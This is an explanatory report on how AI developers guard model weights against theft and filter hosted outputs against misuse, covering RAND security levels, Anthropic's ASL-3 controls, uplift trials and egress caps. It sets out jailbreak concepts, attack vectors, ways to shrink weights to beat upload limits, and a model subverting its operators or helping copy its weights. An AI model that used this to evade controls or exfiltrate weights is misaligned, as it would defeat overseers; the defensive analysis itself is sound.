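# Weight security and output filtering against human misuse of AI models

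## What are these safeguards for, and whom are they meant to stop?

A large language model produces text by using billions of numbers, called weights, to process its input. The weights are set through costly training and encode everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, keep those models' weights on computers they control and sell hosted access. A user sends a request over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own machines and sends back only the answer.

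Some AI models can give real help to a person planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Developers try to prevent this by guarding the weights against theft and by filtering and restricting what users can get out of the hosted model.

The older defence is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic counted it among the baseline protections that covered all its models until May 2025. Users get round it with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that "essentially persuade the model to disregard its default constraints", as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) puts it. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer.

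Whether these safeguards matter depends on uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing serious harm compared with using other available tools. A model that repeats an encyclopedia article on nerve agents gives no uplift, even if the article is alarming.

### Two routes to the same help

A person who wants a model's help with a weapon can either get past the hosted model's safeguards or take the weights and run the model without safeguards.

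If a developer secures the weights perfectly but does little else, anyone with an account can still ask the model for dangerous information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices several leading models of 2025, and 89.6% of the novices reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information (useful for both research and weapons) despite the safeguards.

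Even a perfect filter would not stop someone who stole poorly guarded weights, because the filter runs alongside the model on the developer's computers and a thief has no reason to copy it. Anthropic's products show how separate the filter is from the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so they differ only in the safeguards around those weights. The company offers Fable to the public with blocks on risky biology and cyber work, and offers Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed, to customers it has vetted.

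A stolen model keeps its refusal training, but a thief can remove it with a short further round of training, called fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's public commitment on dangerous capabilities, that a model might be unable to pass any test of its resistance to misuse once outsiders hold the weights. The developer also has no logs of what the thief does and no account to close.

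When a jailbreak is discovered, the developer can retrain the filter against it, and Anthropic aims to do so within days to weeks. Stolen model weights do more lasting damage because nobody can recall them, especially if the thief shares them. But many more people can jailbreak a hosted model, since that takes an account and patience, while stealing weights takes skill and running a large model takes powerful hardware.

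### What "non-autonomous" assumes

Both measures are based on the assumption that the danger comes from the people who use a model, because a non-autonomous model cannot or does not pursue harmful projects by itself. The adversary is then a person, whom a company can identify, refuse or ban.

The argument therefore assumes that the model does not work against its own safeguards. When the filter blocks an answer, the model does not look for another way to send it to the user, and it does not help a thief copy its weights. This assumption limits the argument. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic left "the risk that an AI system attempts to subvert the goals of its operators" to future revisions.

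The assumption also means that people have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result before any harm occurs, and each step gives others outside the AI company a chance to intervene. RAND, an American research organisation, says that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop weapons. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND's proposed layers of safeguards include limits on access to models, precursor screening and deterrence.

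This applies better to biology than to computing, because a cyberattack needs no laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic adopted the two measures together in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Anthropic chose this threshold because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage,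 and because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

A model at CBRN-3 must have both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which relies chiefly on classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which controls access to the weights. But the same policy allowed Anthropic to keep training a powerful model with only the security standard in place. This makes sense under the two-routes argument, because a model without users has nobody to jailbreak it but is already worth stealing.

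Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some of the outside experts who probed it told the company that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. The policy requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. The company tests this on versions without refusal training, because a jailbreak or theft would remove that protection. Anthropic also activated the protections because it wanted them running before it needed them and expected to find faults in them. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to the lower standard. The activation is therefore evidence only that Anthropic could not rule the danger out.

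After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded in its ASL-3 report that the processes behind these weapons require knowledge and skill, often fail and usually contain one or more bottlenecks. Most of what a model could contribute would come through repeated exchanges over a long project. Much of the filter's design follows from this view of dangerous help, so the safeguards do not aim to withhold single well-known facts. Anthropic's example is the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, which the filter often blocks anyway.

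If the claim is right, a filter can let some answers through and still work, provided that nobody can keep extracting good answers week after week. That is why ASL-3 concentrates on universal jailbreaks, and on those that leave the model's abilities intact, since a jailbreak that badly degrades them is of little use to a weapon-maker. Outsiders have to take part of this on trust, because Anthropic understandably withholds the details of the attacks it has in mind to avoid suggesting them to anyone.

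### How much uplift have researchers measured?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The post's writer worked on the largest laboratory trial, which tested whether such scores translate into practical help for novices in the laboratory.

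*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no instructions for reaching them, and could retry as often as they liked. Five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a common laboratory virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

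Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). The safety classifiers were off throughout, so the filters can't explain the result.

Other measurements in the trial tended to favor the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). More of the model group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. Their best estimate was that access to the AI model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes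 a modest reduction in the chance of success, no effect, and more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also explains that with about 6% succeeding in each group, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

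Results on computer-based tasks were quite different from those in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without models, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models can't explain the contrast. Researchers disagree about why the advantage didn't carry over to the laboratory.

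One obstacle to misuse is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that models help with research and planning, but most of the later steps remain physical. She calculates that if a project has seven steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time, and that help with a few steps still leaves the overall chance very low.

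The multiplication is correct, but the result is sensitive to the chance assumed for each step. If a model raised all seven chances from 50% to 71%, matching the trial's 1.42-fold estimate, the whole chain would succeed about 9% of the time, more than eleven times as often. The trial gives little support for such a uniform gain, since the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold improvement for the three core tasks together. The calculation also leaves out the fact that a person with time and money can repeat a failed step.

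The other answer is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reviews the participants' transcripts. It finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and that 2026 models are more accurate. The trial's results fit this explanation fairly well. More than half of the novices managed cell culture without a model, even though it depends heavily on manual skill. The models often failed at DNA assembly, which requires the right sequences and reagents. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

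How reassuring the 2025 result is now depends on which explanation is right. Missing hand skills would limit misuse of a 2026 model nearly as well as a 2025 one, but better models would remove the barrier of wrong advice. The transcripts support the second explanation for at least part of the gap, though only a new trial with current models could show how much novices' laboratory work would improve with more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their novices had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality, since it supplied the laboratory and the materials.

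### What developers conclude about their newest models

Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

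In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September. It also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1. Anthropic made all of these assessments of its own models. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations.

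OpenAI's corresponding class is "High". Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected forthcoming models to reach that class for biology and to enable people with little scientific training to make dangerous biological agents. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help such people make them. OpenAI's overview of Astra rates the model "Critical" for cyber but gives no level for biology.

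These thresholds describe a novice with a science degree, but the cases that have come to light involve scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists' work that could have supported biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one request for help with a grant application, for research to alter the chikungunya virus's transmissibility and ability to evade immunity. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they don't indicate how common such requests are, but they show that a filter designed for novices also has to deal with people who can pass dangerous work off as ordinary research, a concern Anthropic had raised in August.

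The 2025 security standard did not cover attacks by government programmes that target Anthropic specifically, because Anthropic expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm. A year later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and in August it warned that frontier models could speed up state weapons programmes. If those judgements are right, the attackers with most to gain from stolen weights now include some that the 2025 standard was not meant to stop.

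## How do developers keep model weights from being stolen?

How well a developer must guard a model's weights depends on who wants to steal them and what resources they have. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists the ways a thief could reach the weights, sorts thieves into five classes by their resources, and recommends defences against each class. Anthropic names the report among the guidance behind its ASL-3 security standard.

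RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists in national security. They focused on weights partly because weights are easier to guard than the other things that go into a model. The weights are an enormous file that most people who work with a model don't need to read, whereas many employees need to know the model's design, and an engineer could leak it from memory.

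### The ways in

RAND uses "attack vector" for a method that brings a thief closer to the weights, even if it isn't enough on its own to steal them. The report lists 38 of these in nine categories. Four categories are common to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI systems. The rest are nontrivial access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), unauthorised physical access, attacks through the supply chain, and human intelligence (working through people who have access).

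Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real computer systems. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker would be to carry it out in a single operation, usually against an average technology company. They judged eight methods realistic only for the two strongest classes, which consist largely of states. A company needs to defend against those eight only if it wants to stop intelligence agencies as well as criminals.

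The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking but much less about spying, physical intrusion and what states can do. They also agreed that nobody knows how well the AI-specific attacks work. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, since victims discover only some attacks and the most skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years.

Many of these routes are also independent of one another. Excellent defences against hackers do little good if a guard lets a stranger into the server room, or if somebody has left a poorly protected copy of the weights on another system. This is why the list of defences below is long and varied.

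### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should withstand, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table's descriptions of the attackers' resources come from the 2024 report. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research secrets, reproduces them.

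| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Scale of one operation | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, basic encryption, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, tracking of all copies, hardware security keys, outside testing |
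| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state | Physically separate systems, hardware caps on outgoing data, confidential computing |
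| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | Complete isolation from other networks, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

The classes are points on a continuous scale, so real attackers will fall between them. The "standard operations" in the SL4 row are also more common than you might expect from their budget, since the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 a year.

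Starting at SL3, RAND assumes that the attacker may already be inside. Nobody may read the weights directly, including researchers authorised to work on them, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. RAND offers three ways to let people work under this rule. A company can provide a few narrow services that its security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. It can let researchers run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data. Or it can give them full freedom in a sealed room with no network connection, where no storage device may enter or leave.

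The narrow services are hard to check, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets somebody copy the whole model if they can call it without limit. Many of the tools researchers use to debug models and study their inner workings break the SL3 rule because they need full access to the weights.

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run arbitrary code under an output cap, 50 use the sealed room, and 20 copy the weights. The experts disagreed about these limits. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have any authorised access, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

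SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, while SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. RAND asks for so many layers because states hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so a defender has to expect states to break through some layers. For the same reason, SL4 moves the most important protections from software to hardware.

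The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but differed on details of SL3. They disagreed more widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed purpose-built facilities for SL5, with data links that carry information in only one direction.

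### The controls Anthropic reported

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described the main items among more than 100 new security controls. It expected a thief to get in through an employee's device, a supplier, an office or a cloud service, then gain wider access, and finally send the weights out. Most of the controls hinder one of these stages. What follows is the company's account of its own system.

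Under two-party authorisation, an employee who needs access to the weights has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This hinders both a thief who has stolen one person's login and a dishonest employee acting alone. It would fail if two employees worked together, if the second person approved requests without reading them, or if a software flaw let someone bypass the approval system.

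Another gap is that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope. Two-party authorisation therefore applies to people whose dishonesty the standard does not commit to protecting against. By contrast, RAND includes a senior member of the research team among the insiders that SL3 should stop.

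**Allowlists on staff devices.** An allowlist blocks every program that the company has not approved. Ordinary antivirus software blocks only programs that it recognises as harmful. An allowlist makes it hard for a thief to start from an employee's laptop, where many break-ins begin. But Anthropic claims only that its allowlist and detection software together stop "less sophisticated malware". A thief can still exploit a flaw in an approved program, or trick an employee into giving away a password without running anything on her machine.

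An allowlist's protection also depends on how carefully developers review each program before adding it. At SL4, RAND calls for a thorough security review of each one, and it expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict review because it depends on so much third-party code.

A thief who can't reach the weights may try to change the software that handles them. For the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, assigns the most sensitive parts to particular teams, and has programmers sign each change cryptographically. The signature shows whose key approved the change, so it's hard to slip in code anonymously. But a thief who controls a programmer's machine may be able to sign with her key, and reviewers can miss a well-hidden flaw.

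The company uses Claude to help review routine changes so that the extra checks don't slow its engineers too much. RAND would accept more delay, and at SL4 it recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the code around the weights takes effect, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight.

**Monitoring.** Anthropic collects security logs in one place, scans them automatically for unusual activity, and sets out decoys that an honest employee would have no reason to touch. Unlike the other controls, monitoring works against thieves who arrive by any route, if they leave a trace and someone responds in time. A fast theft can end before anyone reads the alert. Intruders with enough control may also alter the logs, so RAND recommends hardware at SL4 that makes this impossible. Decoys are contentious, and many of RAND's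 experts believed they were ineffective.

A cloud partner that hosts one of Anthropic's models must apply controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including access approval, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and regular testing. Otherwise, a thief could target whichever company guarded its copy least well. Each new host still adds exposure, because it brings more buildings and staff that the developer has less control over. RAND's SL3 is stricter and allows no third-party service to access the weights. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet SL4.

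Anthropic's report describes the controls the company installed but gives no results from its testers' simulated attacks. Its next steps include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some staff or systems were still working outside those controls in May 2025. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles, just above its own 5% minimum.

### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

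The remaining ASL-3 control that Anthropic describes, and the one it considers experimental, is a cap on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The cap relies on size, the one respect in which weights are easier to protect than other secrets. A frontier model fills a large disk, while a password or a page of source code is tiny. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that a strict enough cap could protect weights even if a thief fully controlled the servers, and that such a cap is relatively simple to enforce.

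Developers can slow a theft by capping the speed of the connection, since the time it takes to copy the weights is the size of the file divided by that speed. A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Few security teams could count on noticing a theft within two hours, but most would hope to notice one within three months.

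RAND recommends caps far below a megabit per second. For researchers who run their own code at SL3, it suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, for example with a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, removing a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND also mentions a looser quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. One person would need 83 years to remove a terabyte under that quota, but the combined limit matters more, because a thief who controlled 50 accounts, the number RAND offers as a possible maximum, could do it in 20 months.

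#### Why customers set a floor

The cap on a server's outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic needed to answer its users. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, an average of 93 megabits a second. With a cap at that rate, a thief who could use the whole connection would take a 1-terabyte model in a day. A company could set a cap low enough to stretch the theft to the 93 days given above only if it had no more than about one-ninetieth of that traffic.

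These figures are guesses, and the result depends on the ratio between them. Using token counts announced by OpenAI and Google, a reader of the post estimated that a data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text per day and that the weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. At those rates, sending out the weights would take between about two and a half hours and ten days. Current models generate long passages of reasoning before they answer, but a comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) points out that users don't typically need to receive this reasoning. Developers can therefore keep most of that text inside the data centre and set a lower upload limit.

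Another reader objected that someone would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours, and the post's author agreed. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity that the company leaves for busy periods. If that capacity were a fifth of the normal traffic of 1 terabyte a day, the theft would take five days instead of one. The cap therefore makes a thief either work slowly or risk being noticed. It supplements monitoring and is much less useful to a company that doesn't watch its traffic.

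At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit how much data can leave through each connection, including those that serve customers, and suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day would send 7,300 times that much in a year, and could comply only by dividing the traffic among thousands of separately limited systems. A thief who had broken into many of those systems could then take a different piece of the weights from each.

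RAND's experts argued heatedly about output caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not disturb legitimate use, and others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both seem to have had a point, because caps look very strong for research systems, where little data has to leave, and much weaker for a popular public service.

#### How compression changes the sum

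A thief also doesn't need the whole file. Models still perform decently when each parameter takes up 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the size. Many large models are mixtures of experts, made of sub-networks, only some of which process any given input, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. Together these reductions shrink 1 terabyte to 125 gigabytes and cut the transfer time from 93 days to less than 12.

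RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size of their weights is at most a tenth of the actual size. The effective size may be even smaller, because someone who compresses weights only to steal them can accept very slow decompression, and might shrink the file by 16 to 100 times with little loss of the model's ability. This would cut the 93 days to about six with 16-fold compression, and to less than one with 100-fold compression.

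Defenders can use compression too, by shrinking the legitimate text so that the cap can go lower. Rinberg and colleagues do this with a language model, which predicts the next word in a text. If the sending and receiving computers run the same small model, the sender needs to transmit only enough information to correct the model's predictions, and the receiver can rebuild the text exactly. On real conversations with chatbots, the small model Mistral-7B reduced the text to 18% of its size. Versions adapted to particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, reduced it to 9%. At 9%, the cap could be about one-eleventh as high, and the one-day theft would take eleven days.

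The researchers compressed the text further by no longer requiring exact copies. When they asked a model to rewrite its own answers as briefly as possible, the text shrank to about 3% of its original size on mathematics and coding problems. Their most extreme method keeps the powerful model behind the cap and puts a weaker one outside. The weaker model attempts the user's problem, generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt for the powerful model to answer, and then revises its work. Since the powerful model can work out the questions itself, only its ten answers have to cross the cap, at one bit each.

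When this works, the data shrinks to 0.06% to 0.4% of its original size. But it often fails. The method corrected 23 to 72% of the weaker model's wrong answers on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues say it isn't ready for real use. Few customers would pay for the powerful model and accept answers that are often no better than the weaker one's.

Lossless compression of text makes the cap about eleven times tighter, but a thief who needs only a tenth of the file can finish in a tenth of the time, so for now a theft would still take about one day. The cap would protect larger models better, and RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities.

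In May 2025 Anthropic called its own caps on network traffic preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had already broken into its systems in other ways would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Work on the caps had already made Anthropic trace how data leaves its systems, and it thought they could prepare it to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. Caps on network traffic don't stop a person from walking out with a disk, so developers also need guards and locked doors. The caps also don't stop someone from training another model on the answers that customers legitimately receive.

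### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Developers can encrypt weights stored on a disk or sent between data centres. But a processor ordinarily needs the unencrypted weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the machine can read them from memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read.

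RAND sets several conditions for protecting weights with confidential computing, which runs code inside a protected area of the hardware. The protected area must generate the encryption key itself and never release it. It may run only code that the developer has audited and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the response, but cannot output the weights or the key. The hardware must also withstand physical tampering.

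This protection hinders the thieves that a contract with a cloud partner does least to stop, such as a dishonest administrator at the host company or an intruder who has taken over its servers. It offers less protection against someone who gets a harmful program through the audit, because the hardware will run any code with the right signature. It also does nothing to stop users from misusing the model's answers, since the approved code is designed to send them.

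The experts RAND consulted agreed on confidential computing more than on almost anything else, and RAND listed it among its urgent priorities. Yet in mid-2024 the versions available for the graphics processors that run large models had no protection against physical attack, and RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production. For SL5, RAND proposed going further, with devices that can run and fine-tune a model but have no function that outputs its weights. It knew of no existing device of this kind. One open problem was that a large service needs many of these devices, so designers would have to decide whether and how weights may pass between them.

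## How capable a thief can today's defences withstand?

AI companies don't announce which of RAND's security levels they have reached. The most direct estimate comes from *Security*, a talk Lisa Thiergart gave on 30 May 2025. She thought that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. This is one expert's judgement from more than a year ago, and she gave no evidence for any single company. But she sees more than most outsiders because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that plans stronger security with staff from the laboratories.

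Thiergart also said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so any company where this happened had not fully met SL2.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its security programme protects ASL-3 models against most attackers outside governments, such as cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It said that stopping stronger attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next report, says that this position had not changed by August. In that report, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of unknown software flaws.

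Anthropic's statement is credible about its own security, because a company has little to gain from admitting such a weakness. It is weaker evidence about rivals, whose defences Anthropic can't inspect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly judged the whole industry's security to be far short of what it would need to withstand a hostile state's priority attacks.

This puts Anthropic's standard a little below SL3 on RAND's scale. The standard is meant to stop roughly the same outsiders as SL3, but it leaves out insiders whom RAND includes. This fits Thiergart's estimate fairly well.

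ASL-3 is also only a target, and outsiders have little evidence of how well Anthropic meets it. Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common frameworks for security audits. Such audits can show that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but not whether an SL3 attacker would get the weights anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic only 10% for setting measurable containment thresholds, because the company had offered a rough figure for the resources it would spend but none for the protection those resources should provide.

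The August report lists ten controls on the weights, but the public version leaves out caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six. Withholding a list of weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but it means somebody else has to check the full version. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of these reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

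### What has gone wrong so far

In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

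The August risk report describes what appears to be the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic says that it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed the weights or any customer's data.

Anthropic's 90-minute response is reassuring, but the two weeks matter more for weight security, because an egress limit works only if someone notices the theft before it ends. In two weeks, a thief could copy a 1-terabyte model over a connection of about 6.6 megabits a second. Anthropic presumably watches the machines that hold its weights more closely than a contractor's platform, so it would probably notice a theft of weights sooner. Still, a developer that sets its egress limit assuming it would notice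 a theft within a day should have some evidence for that assumption.

The group also got the access that the restricted release was supposed to deny it, and it did so without stealing any weights. Anthropic could at least end that access by closing the route.

Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who stole more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. Neither the engineer nor the Mythos group took weights. But both cases involved people to whom a company or its supplier had given access, and insiders are one of the groups for which ASL-3 makes the largest exception. A lack of announced weight thefts would be little reassurance, since RAND warns that victims discover only some attacks.

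### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It even covers state programmes, provided that they use broad techniques and haven't singled Anthropic out. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed three exclusions:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for instance through new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider
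- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, which can build attacks from software flaws that nobody else knows about
- sophisticated insiders, who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it

The insider exclusion used to be much narrower. Until May 2025 the policy explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which suggests a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insider or any state-compromised insider. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its log of policy changes.

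The change is larger than that description suggests. The old wording required Anthropic to be highly protected against an engineer with access who copied the weights out of greed or anger, and the new wording removed that requirement. The definition also depends on who can *request* access, and Anthropic hasn't said how many people that is. Read literally, the definition could include a cloud company's staff who can get into the machines that run the model, even if nobody has authorised them to touch the weights.

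Anthropic may have been correcting a footnote that never matched its intentions, or it may have found that it couldn't meet the standard as written. It isn't clear from the log which is true. Either way, the company activated a standard it had just made easier to meet.

### Would the excluded thieves gain little?

Anthropic left out states in 2025 because it judged that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This is consistent with the threshold that ASL-3 was meant to guard, which concerned people with basic technical training. A government that already employs weapons scientists has little use for help at that level.

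But the thief may not be the one who uses the model. A state could pass stolen weights to an armed group it supports, or publish them to damage an American company. It would have reasons not to, since it would give up an advantage and the model might be used against it. A dishonest official or a second thief could also take the weights from the state, which might guard them less carefully than the company it robbed. The probability of any of this is hard to estimate, but a novice who did end up with the weights would get the same uplift as if he had stolen them himself.

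A judgement that a stolen model would do little harm can also become outdated. Anthropic tests a model with the methods available at the time, but a thief can keep fine-tuning the copy and connecting it to better tools for years. Nobody can undo the theft, but it becomes less dangerous once anyone can download a model of similar ability.

The low-uplift argument is least convincing for insiders. An employee who knows nothing about weapons could copy the weights and sell them to whoever pays, including the people the threshold describes. A better defence of excluding insiders is that it's very hard to stop a trusted person who needs access to do her job. Anthropic gave a practical reason of this kind in February 2026, when it said that defending against these attackers would take more than it had achieved. That explains why the gap exists, but it's no reason to think the gap is safe.

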